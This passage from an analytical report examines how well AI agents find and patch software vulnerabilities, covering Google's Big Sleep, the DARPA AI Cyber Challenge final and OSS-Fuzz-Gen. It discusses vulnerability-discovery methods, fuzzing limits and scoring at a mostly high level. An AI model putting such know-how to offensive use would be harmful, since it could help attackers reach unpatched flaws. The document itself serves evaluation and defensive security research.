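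The hypothesis was wrong in its details, but it led the agent to the right area. Google Project Zero compares this to a human researcher starting with one idea and ending up with a slightly different bug. The agent explained the cause precisely only after the crash. A field that normally holds a column number can also hold a special negative value, and the function didn't allow for it. The agent then wrote a test for that mistake and a summary that the team considered almost ready to send. SQLite's developers fixed the bug on the day they received the report, before the bug appeared in an official release.

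The agent's copy of SQLite had assertions switched on. Assertions are checks that stop the program when a programmer's assumption is false, and the crash was one of these checks failing. A failed assertion can be harmless, but in an ordinary release, which omits the check, SQLite would write before the start of an array in memory, and an attacker could probably exploit that. The team explains this consequence in its commentary, while the published extracts from the agent's log stop at the failed assertion.

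| Step | Who or what did it in 2024 | Does ordinary software work demand it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Choosing a target | People chose SQLite and filtered the commits | Yes, when deciding what to review |
| Forming a hypothesis | The model, from a commit that people supplied | Yes, when reviewing a change for related mistakes |
| Tracing code | The model, with the scaffold's code browser | Yes |
| Constructing an input | The model, helped by what it had already learned about SQLite | Yes, when writing a test |
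| Running and debugging | The model, with the scaffold's debugger and SQLite's own assertion | Yes |
| Judging security relevance | People, as far as the extracts show | Only in part |

The model's prior knowledge of SQLite helped it construct an input. The team noticed that the model often went straight to a suitable built-in feature without looking it up, and remarked that the agent seemed to know a lot more about SQLite than they did. SQLite is open source and widely discussed, so the model had probably learned about it in training. The same agent might do worse on a company's private code.

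On this evidence, the discovery required little from the model beyond general coding skill. A capable programmer reviewing the same commit could have done everything in the middle four rows and reported the failed assertion as an ordinary bug. But Big Sleep had no issue report to work from and had to decide which of many possible problems to pursue, so this doesn't show that SWE-bench tests what Big Sleep did.

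How well the agent made that decision depends on how many attempts it had. The team refers to "this successful run" and mentions behaviour it saw elsewhere, but doesn't report how many commits or runs it tried. Success on the first run would mean the agent was good at deciding what to pursue, whereas success after thousands of runs would owe much to repeated sampling, and the scaffold would deserve more of the credit.

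### Why fuzzing missed the bug

Fuzzers had tested SQLite heavily for years, so the team looked into why they had missed the bug. The main reason was their configuration. OSS-Fuzz's harness left out the extension that contained the bug, and another harness used a version of the function from before the bug existed. A third setup could fuzz the same command-line program the agent used, but hardly anyone seemed to be running that setup.

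The team then tried that third setup itself with AFL, a coverage-guided fuzzer, after checking that the starting inputs contained the necessary keywords. AFL hadn't found the bug after 150 CPU-hours. The team also tried making the task easier, for example by adding the keywords to AFL's dictionary, and concluded that AFL would find the bug quickly only from an input very close to the one that causes the crash. Code coverage was a poor guide here because a fuzzer can run every line of a function without trying the one value it mishandles.

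The failed fuzzing attempt is decent evidence that the bug wasn't trivial, since the team had used hindsight to help the fuzzer, but it's poor evidence that the agent was better than fuzzing. The 150 CPU-hours amount to about six days on one processor core, roughly a fifth of the 30 runs of a day each that fuzzing researchers recommend, and the team didn't publish how much computing the agent used. AFL is also badly suited to database queries, because SQLite rejects most randomly altered queries before they reach any interesting code. In 2024, the Big Sleep team itself thought a target-specific fuzzer would probably be at least as effective at finding vulnerabilities.

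*Stronger with every update* (2026), from Google's Chrome security team, describes fuzzing as still especially effective for bugs that arise from interactions between distant parts of the code.

### What Google has disclosed about later discoveries

Google has explained much less about how Big Sleep made its later discoveries. One was CVE-2025-6965, a critical SQLite flaw that attackers already knew about. Joyce (2025), in *Cloud CISO Perspectives*, credits this discovery to Big Sleep together with Google's threat intelligence group. According to The Record's *Google says ‘Big Sleep’ AI tool found bug hackers planned to use*, the group's analysts had seen signs that attackers were preparing to use an unknown flaw but couldn't identify it. They passed on their limited evidence, and Google used Big Sleep to isolate the flaw.

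This makes the first two steps very different from those in the 2024 case, when nobody knew whether the code contained a vulnerability. In 2025 the analysts had good reason to believe one existed, as an agent does in a benchmark task. Joyce writes that a person would have had to pore over two versions of the source code to find the flaw. The agent may have compared two versions as well, but she doesn't describe what it did.

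SecurityWeek asked for technical details and Google refused, so it's unclear what the analysts told the agent. The work was close to a reproduction task if they had narrowed the search to one part of SQLite, but closer to open-ended discovery if they knew only that the flaw was somewhere in SQLite. The case shows that Big Sleep can be useful in an investigation, but not how well it finds vulnerabilities without analysts' help.

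In August 2025, after a large-scale run of Big Sleep, Google published its first list of the agent's discoveries, which contained 20 vulnerabilities. iTnews' *Google publishes 20 new vulnerabilities found by its Big Sleep AI* reports that the affected software included a multimedia framework, printer filters and an embeddable JavaScript engine. All 20 had the same priority for fixing, though their impact ratings ranged from low to high. Techzine's *Google’s AI Big Sleep discovers twenty new security vulnerabilities in open source* names the video software FFmpeg and the image software ImageMagick among the targets and says Google was keeping the details confidential under its usual disclosure procedures.

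Google spokesperson Kimberly Samra said that the agent found and reproduced each vulnerability without human intervention, and that a human expert was involved before Google reported it (quoted in Dataconomy, 2025). By her account, the agent did the middle four steps and a person did at least part of the last one. She doesn't say who chose the projects or whether people again supplied commits as starting points. As with AISLE's 12 OpenSSL flaws, how much the expert contributed depends on how many findings the expert rejected, and Samra gives no figure.

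Big Sleep's discoveries in image, video and printing software add to the evidence from SQLite, because detailed knowledge of a single program can't explain them. But most of these projects are well-known and open-source, so the model may have learned about many of them in training.

BTW Media reports that Apple's November 2025 security notes for Safari 26.1 credit Big Sleep in several fixes to WebKit, Safari's browser engine. Apple's credit is better evidence that the flaws were real than an announcement from Google would be, but it doesn't show who did each step of the discovery.

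For V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, part of the last step has moved from people to the scaffold. The Chromium Projects' *Quarterly Updates* (2026) describe new test modes that separate crashes in experimental features from crashes that matter in production. Google's agents can use these modes to check all their V8 findings automatically, and Big Sleep now runs on V8 as a fully automated pipeline. People still decide which crashes count, but they do so in advance and build that decision into the test modes.

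Google has also automated the choice of target in Chrome. It runs Big Sleep and another tool, CodeMender, every 24 hours on all changes to the browser's code, much as the 2024 experiment started from recent commits. Google credits these runs with stopping more than 20 vulnerabilities from reaching production in May 2026. Google reports in the same post that Chrome's developers fixed 1,072 security bugs across two releases, but that total includes bugs from sources other than Big Sleep, such as a separate Gemini-based agent that the Chrome team built in early 2026.

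*A summer of security* directs readers to a public tracker for the Big Sleep vulnerabilities that Google has disclosed. Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* (2026) separately lists dozens of reports to Apple, Samsung and other companies up to the end of October 2026. It has no column for reports that came from an AI agent, so anyone who used it as Big Sleep's record could credit the agent with work that people did by hand. CVE records also have no standard tag for AI discoveries, as Help Net Security notes.

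### Telling security skill from general reasoning

A step's subject does not reliably show which skills it needs, and a step that involves a memory error may not need security skill. Finding a write outside an array can take the same reasoning as finding out why an invoice shows the wrong total, because both involve working out which values can reach a line of code and whether the code handles all of them. Conversely, tracing code is routine work, but in some programs it requires detailed knowledge of how memory gets reused after the program releases it.

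Matched tasks could help separate general reasoning from security-specific skill. Researchers could plant two kinds of mistake in the same codebase, equally hard to reach, one producing wrong answers and the other memory errors. They would then give several models the same kind of starting commit for each. If finding the mistakes depends mostly on general reasoning, a model's success rate should be similar on both kinds. A model that finds 60% of the mistakes that produce wrong answers and 20% of those that produce memory errors probably lacks a security-specific skill.

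A further run could show whether the model lacks knowledge or skill. The researchers could give it a page of notes on how memory errors arise, with nothing about the target. If its success on memory errors rises from 20% to 55%, it could already do the reasoning and was mainly short of facts. If its success stays at 20%, it has trouble applying the facts. The researchers should also run a version that only tells the model to look for a vulnerability, since that one instruction made a big difference to Gemini 1.5 Flash.

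Some companies already put security knowledge into the scaffold. Help Net Security's *Google’s AI security agents found 100+ critical software vulnerabilities* (2026) describes a tool, separate from Big Sleep, from Google's security consultancy, Mandiant. One agent drafts a threat model, which describes the software and marks the parts to skip, and a person reviews it. Other agents then find where user input enters the program, gather the relevant code and suggest possible flaws of particular kinds, such as missing permission checks. Several agents assess each possible flaw against rules that Mandiant's consultants wrote, and the consultants reproduce every finding that passes.

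Mandiant evidently thinks the rules are worth writing, which suggests that general reasoning alone isn't enough. But the published description doesn't compare results with and without the rules, so they may add a great deal or hardly anything. The tool's 12 CVEs so far don't show how much the rules help, because consultants' knowledge went into both the search and the checking.

A model's familiarity with the code can skew any of these tests. Mandiant grades its tool on synthetic codebases because models may have seen the public vulnerability datasets in training and could recall the answers. Big Sleep couldn't have remembered the 2024 bug because it was new, but it could have drawn on knowledge of how SQLite works. Planting the same mistake in an unfamiliar database engine would show how much that knowledge helped.

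Judging security relevance needs its own test. Researchers could give a model reproduced bugs and ask it to separate the exploitable ones from the rest. The Mythos report on curl was much more accurate about bugs than about vulnerabilities, which suggests that a model can be good at finding flaws but much worse at judging their security relevance. Most of the rejected claims concerned behaviour that curl had already documented, so the errors may have come from a lack of information about curl's rules for what counts as a vulnerability. Giving the model those rules and asking it to sort the same findings again would test that explanation.

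## The DARPA AI Cyber Challenge: language models, fuzzers and engineering

DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, ran a competition that allows comparisons between systems, unlike Google's account of a single successful run by its Big Sleep agent. In the final of the AI Cyber Challenge in August 2025, seven autonomous systems for finding and patching vulnerabilities, called cyber reasoning systems, searched the same code with the same budgets. The organisers had planted most of the bugs, so they could count what the systems missed as well as what they found.

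The fullest analysis of the competition is *SoK* by Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), which draws on the organisers' database and the source code of all seven systems. About half of its 21 authors belonged to Team Atlanta, which won, and the rest to two other finalist teams or to Kudu Dynamics, the company that organised the final. They had access that outsiders lacked, but they were also assessing their own work, and some of their baseline tools came from the winning system.

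### How the final worked

The final lasted about 143 hours. Each team could spend up to $85,000 on cloud computing and $50,000 on language models. Teams couldn't interact with their systems after deploying them, according to *PatchIsland* (2026), a paper about Team Atlanta's patching agents. *ATLANTIS* (2025), the same team's description of its whole system, adds that the systems had no internet access except to approved language models and build resources.

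The organisers prepared 53 challenge projects from real open-source software. They scored the 48 that already had fuzzing harnesses and left out the five that didn't. The 48 projects came from 24 codebases, which ranged from 16,000 to 4.9 million lines.

The challenge used 63 vulnerabilities in these projects, 40 in C code and 23 in Java. Experts wrote most of them by hand, modelled on past bugs, so that language models couldn't have seen them in training. A few were real, previously unknown flaws that the organisers found while preparing the projects. The 63 covered 34 categories, including flaws that let an attacker read files outside a permitted folder or run unauthorised commands, so they were more varied than the memory errors in CyberGym.

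Sixteen of the projects used what the organisers called full mode, in which the bugs could be anywhere in the codebase. The other 32 used delta mode, in which the system also received a recent change to the code and had to find a bug that appeared only after that change. Changes that contained a planted bug were between 163 and 1,407 lines long. Delta mode therefore gave a strong hint about where the bug was, much like the commit that led Big Sleep to its SQLite bug.

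A proof of vulnerability, the competition's name for a proof of concept, earned one or two points depending on how quickly it arrived. A patch earned three to six, because a fix saves developers more work. Systems could also earn up to a point for judging whether another tool's bug report was valid. Correctly grouping the proof, patch and report for one vulnerability earned up to seven points, and grouping them wrongly lost up to seven. A system also lost part of its score on a project if many of its submissions were wrong, though a system that was right half the time lost only 6%.

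Together, the teams found 54 of the 63 planted vulnerabilities and patched 43, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). DARPA originally announced 70 planted vulnerabilities and later corrected the number. It also reports that the teams patched 68% of the vulnerabilities they identified, but 68% is the share of all 63 planted vulnerabilities. The teams patched 80% of the 54 they identified.

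DARPA presents these results as a large improvement on the 2024 semifinal, in which teams found 37% of the planted bugs and patched 25%. Some of the improvement must be real, but the rules, bugs and budgets had also changed. In the semifinal, a system could score for a patch only if it had also produced its own proof. In the final, the organisers tested each patch against proofs from every team, so a system that was good at patching bugs but bad at finding them could do much better.

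The figure of 54 is also the combined total for seven systems, none of which came close to it alone. In the table below, each team's number of accepted proofs is its submissions multiplied by its accuracy rate.

| Team | Final score | Points for finding | Points for patching | Accepted proofs | Spent on language models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Team Atlanta | 392.8 | 79.6 | 171.0 | 43 | $29,400 |
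| Trail of Bits | 219.4 | 52.4 | 100.9 | 28 | $21,100 |
| Theori | 210.7 | 54.3 | 101.6 | 34 | $11,500 |
| Fuzzing Brain | 153.7 | 52.3 | 68.8 | 28 | $12,200 |
| Shellphish | 135.9 | 47.8 | 54.3 | 28 | $2,900 |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 105.0 | 70.1 | 14.2 | 41 | $1,100 |
| Lacrosse | 9.6 | 1.5 | 4.9 | 1 | $600 |

The final score is a poor measure of how well a system finds vulnerabilities, and so a poor basis for choosing one to search new code. The team 42-b3yond-6ug came sixth overall but second at finding vulnerabilities. It lost most of its patching points because of a bug in the code that submitted its patches.

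### Two ways to find a bug

All seven systems ran many fuzzers in parallel, and six used a language model to help the fuzzers. The model read a harness, worked out what kind of input it expected and wrote a short Python script to produce such inputs. The fuzzer then used these as seeds, the starting inputs that it alters at random. When the fuzzer stopped reaching new code, four systems had a model look at where it was stuck and write an input to get past that point. Team Atlanta, Theori and Shellphish also had models describe the structure of a file format, so that the fuzzer could vary a file without making it unreadable.

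In the other approach, the model itself searches for the bug. An agent reads the code, usually with help from tools that analyse code without running it, and lists places that might be faulty. The system discards the unlikely ones, and another agent tries to write an input that triggers each remaining candidate, checking the result and trying again if it fails. Team Atlanta, Theori and Shellphish split this last job between two agents, one to get the program to reach the suspect line and another to make it fail there.

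Five teams used both approaches. 42-b3yond-6ug and Lacrosse relied on fuzzing for their proofs, though Lacrosse also had models list possible bugs for it to try to patch.

All five teams that had models write triggering inputs passed those inputs to their fuzzers, including the ones that failed. An input with one wrong field doesn't prove that a bug exists, but a fuzzer that starts from it may find the right value by chance. Three of the teams also passed information from the fuzzers to the models, such as which parts of the code the fuzzers had reached. Crediting only the model or only the fuzzer for a bug found this way makes little sense, since both might have missed it working alone.

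Four teams also gave their agents advice on particular categories of vulnerability. This is security knowledge that people added to the scaffold, like the rules Mandiant's consultants wrote. Zhang and colleagues didn't run the systems without it, so their results don't show how much it helped.

### What plain fuzzing would have found

Finding a planted bug is little evidence of AI capability if an ordinary fuzzer would also have found it. Zhang and colleagues therefore tested whether parallel fuzzing without a language model could find the planted bugs. They fuzzed only the harnesses that could reach a planted bug, using 16 processor cores per harness for up to six hours. They did this three times and counted a bug as found if any run found it. The experiment took 8,906 CPU-hours.

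| Language | Planted bugs | Plain fuzzing found | Only the competing systems found | Nobody found |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| C | 40 | 30 | 8 | 2 |
| Java | 23 | 4 | 14 | 5 |
| Both | 63 | 34 | 22 | 7 |

The organisers deliberately made most of the bugs in Wireshark, shadowsocks and systemd easy to find, so that they could test patching and the removal of duplicates. These three projects account for 21 of the 40 C bugs. If plain fuzzing found all 21, it found only nine of the other 19. The result for C therefore doesn't mean that fuzzers can find three-quarters of the bugs in C programs generally.

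The conditions also partly explain the low figure for Java. Java programs often need highly structured inputs, and OSS-Fuzz supplies worse seeds for them. Several of the Java bugs also make the program hang or run out of memory, which fuzzers handle badly.

Plain fuzzing had an important advantage over the competing systems because Zhang and colleagues ran it on the harnesses that led to bugs. The competitors had 301 harnesses to cover and did not know which ones those were. Together, they still found 32 of the 34 bugs that plain fuzzing found, plus the 22 that it missed. Every system except Lacrosse found between 7 and 16 of those 22.

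Fifteen of the 22 bugs were in delta mode, where the system knew which lines had changed. That share is large partly because plain fuzzing missed more bugs in delta mode. Both of the C bugs that nobody found were in delta mode, and the five Java ones all appear to be full-mode bugs in PDFBox, a library for reading PDF files. If so, the systems found 15 of the 17 delta-mode bugs that plain fuzzing missed and 7 of the 12 in full mode. Knowing which lines had changed probably helped, but the systems also found bugs without that information.

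Triggering these 22 bugs mostly required ordinary programming knowledge, such as familiarity with common formats and encodings. Some bugs needed an input in a complicated format, such as a spreadsheet or a PDF containing a form, and the systems could work out the format from the source code. Others could be reached only by meeting a condition that random changes almost never satisfy, for example that the data must be validly compressed or match a certain text pattern. Fuzzers struggle with these bugs because they get no feedback when an input is nearly right, so they can't improve it step by step.

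The bugs that no system found show the limits of this ability. Triggering the two in C required a chain of encryption or encoding steps, and Zhang and colleagues think the models' small errors added up over those steps. In PDFBox, a bug that made the program hang kept stopping the fuzzer before it could reach deeper code. A person might have patched that bug temporarily and carried on, but none of the systems tried this.

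### How much credit language models deserve

Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the advantage over plain fuzzing to language models. They argue that teams most often added to plain fuzzing by using models to write inputs, and that only a few improved their fuzzers in other ways. Trail of Bits, Theori and Fuzzing Brain mostly combined basic parallel fuzzing with language models, and all three found several bugs that plain fuzzing missed.

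The main rival explanation for the delta-mode results is directed fuzzing, an older technique in which the fuzzer favours inputs that bring execution closer to chosen lines of code. Team Atlanta and 42-b3yond-6ug both used it, but neither found a delta-mode bug that the teams without it had missed.

This evidence is reasonable but indirect, because nobody ran the same system with its language models switched off. Theori also collected seeds before the competition, and good seeds can let a fuzzer find bugs without help from a model. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a longer run, another fuzzer or some teams' private seeds could have raised the baseline above 34.

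The results for 42-b3yond-6ug are harder to attribute to language models. The team limited models to supporting roles such as writing seeds, and it spent $1,100 on them, about a nineteenth of what Trail of Bits spent. It still had 41 accepted proofs to Trail of Bits' 28, and it found at least seven bugs that plain fuzzing missed. A small number of model-written seeds may have been enough, or the team's improvements to its fuzzers may have accounted for much of the result. The two totals aren't a reliable comparison of methods, because Trail of Bits' system stopped scoring partway through the final.

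Spending on language models closely follows the final ranking, with only Theori and Fuzzing Brain out of order. But patching, which depends on language models, earned the teams more points than any other category, and a system that runs longer also has more time to spend money. The link between spending and points for finding vulnerabilities is much weaker.

An experiment would settle the matter by running each system on the same bugs with and without its models, using the same seeds, fuzzers and computing time. If 42-b3yond-6ug's system found 41 bugs with models and 38 without, its fuzzers would account for most of its finds. If it found only 25 without them, a cheap use of models would have made a big difference.

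### Patches that pass every test and are still wrong

Zhang and colleagues also tested how well agents could patch the 63 bugs under favourable conditions. They compared Claude Code, Anthropic's general-purpose coding agent, with MultiRetrieval, a simple agent from Team Atlanta's system that searches the code and proposes patches. Both used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. Each agent received an input that triggered the bug, the sanitizer's report and the crash's stack trace. Each agent had three runs and could propose up to three patches in each run.

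A script checked that the program still compiled, that the input no longer triggered the bug and that the functional tests passed. Two security experts then read the patches to see whether each one really fixed the problem.

| Agent | Bugs with a patch that passed the automatic checks | Bugs the experts considered fixed | Share that passed the checks but failed review | Cost of model use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
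| Claude Code | 53 of 63 | 33 of 63 | 37.7% | $120 |
| MultiRetrieval | 57 of 63 | 31 of 63 | 45.6% | $222 |

A benchmark that relied on the automatic checks would have given MultiRetrieval 90% and Claude Code 84%. After the experts' review, the scores fall to 49% and 52%. Claude Code's two-bug lead is too small to show that it is better, but both agents look much less capable than they did under the automatic checks. SWE-bench grades patches in much the same way as those checks, by running tests.

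Some of the bad patches stopped the crash without fixing its cause, for instance by putting a fixed limit on a loop that should have ended by itself. Others blocked one route to the bug but left another open. In an image library, one patch removed the crash but gave pixels at the edge of the picture the wrong colours, an error the project's tests didn't check for.

These results suggest that patching a known vulnerability is mostly general coding work, since a general agent did about as well as one built for security. But MultiRetrieval is a minimal agent, and a more elaborate one might have done better. The two agents also fixed largely the same bugs, with 28 in common. Many of these needed only a standard repair, such as checking a length before copying data.

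Some of the mistakes did come from missing specialist knowledge. In Wireshark, a program for inspecting network traffic, agents confused the length stated in a packet with the length the program had verified. Knowing which values an outsider controls is basic to security work, but it is seldom needed for an ordinary bug report.

The competing systems patched 16 bugs that neither agent could fix, but they had newer models as well as specialised scaffolds. *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*, a slide presentation by DARPA's programme manager Andrew Carney, lists Claude Sonnet 4 among the models that Trail of Bits used most and o4-mini among Team Atlanta's. Both models came out after Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the extra patches can't be credited to the scaffolds alone.

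The systems' patches also failed review fairly often. Among the teams with many correct patches, Team Atlanta got 84% right and Trail of Bits 79%. Theori got 32% right and Fuzzing Brain 23%, mainly because they submitted bursts of bad patches on one or two projects. Shellphish submitted only 11 patches, all correct, after filtering them strictly, partly by fuzzing each patched program for five minutes.

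### Why reliability decided the ranking

Team Atlanta scored almost 80% more than Trail of Bits. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most of the gaps between teams came from whether their systems kept working for the whole 143 hours. Trail of Bits and Theori competed well early on but almost stopped scoring after the third and fourth of the final's seven phases.

The most likely cause is a Wireshark project in the third phase. Its 47 compiled harnesses took up about 20.9 GB each, roughly a terabyte in total, which could crash a system that didn't manage its disk space carefully. The diagnosis is uncertain because teams chose which logs to send to the organisers.

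Lacrosse's failure is better documented. The machine that assigned work to the rest of its system ran out of memory and never recovered. By then the system had produced more than 1,200 proofs, all for the same bug. Team Atlanta's system did no useful work on any of the projects based on Apache POI, a Java library for Office documents. The teams had already had three unscored practice rounds to find such faults.

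Smaller mistakes also made systems lose bugs that they had effectively found. One bug in systemd caused a crash only on the second run of the same input. The organisers ran each input 100 times, but some systems ran it once, got no crash and discarded a valid proof. In shadowsocks, five planted bugs were copies of one mistake in a single large function, and several systems discarded some of them as duplicates. Another bug appeared only with a particular sanitizer, and only Trail of Bits handled it correctly.

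Zhang and colleagues estimate that a system using only their baseline techniques would have finished in the top three if it had worked reliably. This is striking, given how much effort went into the more advanced methods. The estimate isn't obviously self-serving, since it gives Team Atlanta's techniques less credit for the win. But Zhang and colleagues didn't build such a system, and a real one would have faced the same disk, memory and build problems that made the others fail.

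Like reliability, submission strategy was a non-technical factor in the results. Theori had more points than Trail of Bits before penalties, but it lost 16.3 points for inaccurate submissions and finished 8.7 points behind. It therefore came third partly because of how many doubtful patches it chose to submit.

A benchmark that tests a model in a prepared environment leaves out nearly all of this. In CyberGym, the program is already compiled, the right sanitizer is switched on, and each task starts afresh, so a failure in one doesn't affect the next. Suppose system A finds 60% of the bugs in any project it gets to work on, but stops working after three of seven equal phases. It will find about 26% of the bugs overall. System B works throughout and finds 40%. A benchmark that measures only how many bugs each system finds while it is working would rank A well ahead, although B would find many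 more overall.

Such a benchmark can still be a good measure of the model. In the final, systems kept running mostly because of the skill of the engineers who built them, and a test of the model alone should probably exclude that skill. But using the score to predict yield is a problem, because yield depends on the whole system.

Models may also take over some of the engineering. Fuzzing Brain, one of the smallest teams, had AI write over 90% of its code and still came fourth. No team had a model diagnose and repair a broken build or a full disk during the competition, but Zhang and colleagues suggest this as a direction for research. If models take over that work, keeping a search running will become one of the abilities of a good model, though one closer to general coding skill than to security skill.

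### The bugs that nobody planted

Because the projects were real software, the systems could also find bugs that the organisers hadn't planted, which are closer to field discoveries than planted bugs are. Several projects contained no planted bugs and were used only to search for unknown ones.

In August 2025, DARPA announced 18 vulnerabilities that had not been planted, six in C and 12 in Java, along with 11 patches. The maintainers of systemd had found and fixed one of the 18 in parallel. Zhang and colleagues later counted 12 patches and 25 distinct vulnerabilities in ten projects. Ten of the vulnerabilities were in C and 15 were in Java.

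Neither source explains the difference. A likely explanation is that DARPA announced its figure straight after the final, and the later analysis of the complete records identified more bugs or separated some that DARPA had treated as duplicates. The difference doesn't come from DARPA's correction to the number of planted bugs, which also fell by seven, from 70 to 63. The number of planted bugs that teams had found stayed at 54, so no team had found the seven that DARPA removed, whereas teams found all 25 on the later list.

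Either total calls for some caution because maintainers might well decide that some of the bugs aren't vulnerabilities, as the curl team did with four of the five in the Mythos report. Four of the 25 are arithmetic overflows in C code, and most of the Java ones make a program run out of memory or stack space. Only two are listed as buffer overflows, one in curl and one in Wireshark. Zhang and colleagues give only the kind of failure for each bug because disclosure to maintainers was still under way.

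The final also tested this kind of judgement directly. The organisers sent out 13 bug reports in the style of an automatic code checker, eight of which were valid. 42-b3yond-6ug judged ten correctly and Shellphish nine. Calling every report valid would have got eight right, so these systems showed little skill at telling real reports from false ones. With only 13 reports, though, the results could easily have been different.

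Counting unplanted bugs also changes the cost per discovery. DARPA puts the average cost of a competition task at about $152. Carney counts any success as a task, whether a proof, a patch, a judgement on a report or a grouping. By his figures, the teams spent about $359,000 in total. They found 72 distinct bugs, 54 planted and 18 unplanted, so each cost about $5,000 on average. That includes patching and cases where several teams found the same bug.

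For checking a benchmark, the most useful comparison is between each team's results on planted bugs, which work like a benchmark, and its results on unplanted bugs, which the benchmark should predict. According to Carney's presentation, Team Atlanta found the most unplanted vulnerabilities and also scored the most points for finding planted ones, while Theori led on both measures for Java.

These two matches are encouraging, but they only concern first place. Every team found at least one unplanted vulnerability, including Lacrosse, which had a single accepted proof in the whole competition. Trail of Bits, which came second, mentions one unplanted vulnerability in its own account (2025). With only 25 bugs and seven teams, differences below first place may be too small to mean anything.

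Reliability alone could also produce a match, because a system that keeps running has more time to find both kinds of bug. This is less of a concern because the appendix to Zhang and colleagues' paper lists 24 of the 25 unplanted bugs in projects from the second phase, before Trail of Bits and Theori stopped scoring. Planted bugs also appear in later phases, so it would be fairer to compare the teams only on second-phase bugs.

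A benchmark score usually has to predict results on different software, often months later. Even a close match between results on planted and unplanted bugs would show less than that, because both kinds of bug were in the same projects and the systems searched for them at the same time, with the same harnesses and budgets. More than half of the unplanted bugs came from PDFBox and Apache POI, so a system that happened to handle those two libraries well could do well on both kinds of bug.

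### The released systems on live projects

All seven teams released their systems as open source, so in principle anyone can test them on current software. *OSS-CRS* (Chin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes how hard this was in practice. Team Atlanta's system needed more than 20 virtual machines and 42 TiB of storage in a cloud environment that the organisers shut down after the final. Each system also had its own version of the same basic components, such as the code that tracks spending on language models.

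Chin and colleagues call all seven systems largely unusable outside their original teams. This seems too strong, because they also report that three teams later released versions that run on a single machine and that a fourth published instructions for running its system that way. Trail of Bits says its system runs on a laptop.

To make the systems easier to reuse, Chin and colleagues built a framework that runs them on one machine with fixed limits on processors, memory and spending. They moved Team Atlanta's system to this framework and ran it on eight OSS-Fuzz projects. It found ten previously unknown bugs, three of high severity. Nobody had planted these bugs, and finding them showed that the system could succeed outside the competition's own projects.

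Some of the people who built the winning system reported this result, and it covers only that system. Checking whether the competition ranked the seven systems correctly would require running several of them on the same live projects. The framework should make that possible, and it should also let researchers combine one team's fuzzers with another's language-model agents to see which part finds the bugs. The framework still relies on projects that OSS-Fuzz can already build and fuzz.

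## OSS-Fuzz bugs found through model-written test harnesses

The organisers of the AI Cyber Challenge supplied the fuzzing harnesses for the final, but on most projects someone has to write them. Google's OSS-Fuzz team built OSS-Fuzz-Gen, a system that gives this job to a language model. The model writes ordinary test code, which a conventional fuzzer then uses to find bugs.

### How OSS-Fuzz-Gen works

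When the work became public in Google's *AI-Powered Fuzzing* (2023), the model could only draft a harness and repair compile errors. Google's *Leveling Up Fuzzing* (2024) describes a longer process:

1. The system picks a function to test. Google labels one of its selection rules "far reach, low coverage", which suggests that it favours functions leading to a lot of code that existing harnesses seldom run.
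2. The model receives the function's source code, along with code that calls it, and writes a harness.
3. The system compiles the harness. If that fails, the model gets the error messages and tries again.
4. The fuzzer runs the harness briefly, since an instant crash usually means that the harness is wrong. In one example, a harness for SQLite tried to open data in a table it had never created. The model added a command to create the table.
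5. The fuzzer runs the corrected harness for much longer. After a crash, the model reads the crash report and the code and decides whether the harness or the project is at fault. In an example from the compression library Snappy, it correctly blamed the harness, which had released memory that Snappy was still using.

*How Effective Are They?* (2023), a study of model-written harnesses, found that an early version of OSS-Fuzz-Gen repaired build errors but ignored errors that the harness caused while running. Google merged an improvement from the study's researchers. In November 2024, people still reviewed crashes before Google reported them, and Google thought its results probably contained vulnerabilities it had not yet identified.

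### The 2024 results and what coverage shows

By November 2024 Google had reported 26 vulnerabilities from this work to maintainers, including CVE-2024-9143 in OpenSSL. The new harnesses had also reached more than 370,000 additional lines of code across 272 C and C++ projects. Google doesn't give the number of harnesses, crashes or rejected reports behind the 26, so readers can't calculate a success rate.

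Google's project page for OSS-Fuzz-Gen now lists 30 bugs, 19 of which are out-of-bounds memory reads. SC Media reports that the first 26 were all found using code-bison, an older Google model. Google's list names only "Vertex AI", its cloud platform, as the model for every bug. If SC Media is right, finding these bugs didn't require an especially capable model.

Coverage, the amount of code that a test runs, is an intermediate outcome and, as the SQLite bug showed, can be a poor guide to whether a fuzzer will find a bug. The 2024 totals average one reported vulnerability for about every 14,000 newly covered lines, but that average can't be used to predict where the bugs will be. Google's page also lists the 21 projects with the largest coverage gains, and none of them is among the 18 projects it names as having bugs. The lists therefore give no evidence that the largest gains led to the most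 discoveries. They don't prove that the two are unrelated either, because chance alone would put only one or two projects on both lists, and some bugs are in projects Google hasn't named.

Percentage gains are a worse measure. Google's most impressive figure, an increase of about 7,000%, comes from a project where the existing harnesses compiled only 210 lines and covered 77 of them, while the new ones covered 5,434. In another project, the old harnesses covered no lines and the new ones covered 34,493, but the table gives the relative gain as 0%.

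### Why years of fuzzing missed the OpenSSL bug

CVE-2024-9143 is a bug in OpenSSL's code for elliptic curves, mathematical objects used in much modern encryption. Low-level functions in that code let a program define its own curve by supplying the numbers directly. According to OpenSSL's advisory of October 16, 2024, certain invalid numbers make these functions read or write outside an array.

Hardly any software can supply such numbers. The protocols that OpenSSL's developers know of either choose a curve by name or use an encoding that can't represent the problematic values. Certificates use that encoding, so a fuzzer that only fed certificates to OpenSSL would never have triggered the bug. Finding it required a harness that called the low-level functions with numbers the fuzzer chose. Google says the existing human-written harnesses couldn't have found the bug, which had probably been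 there for two decades.

These inputs are rare, which also explains why OpenSSL rated the flaw Low and didn't issue a special release. A harness that calls a low-level function directly can reach bugs that other harnesses can't, but attackers may not be able to reach them either. It is fair to count CVE-2024-9143 as a field discovery if the count records its severity.

A harness can also reach the right function and still miss the bug. In cJSON, a library for reading the JSON data format, OSS-Fuzz-Gen found a vulnerability in a function that already had a human-written harness. Google points out that the same lines of code can behave differently under different settings.

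Other harnesses contain mistakes that hide bugs. In *Quality-Assured Fuzz Harness Generation via the Four Principles Framework*, Sheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) used a model to audit 586 OSS-Fuzz harnesses and reported 53 faults, of which maintainers confirmed 45. One OpenSSL harness called the library's functions in the wrong order. After the researchers repaired it, the fuzzer found a memory error that had been in an encryption routine for more than 25 years.

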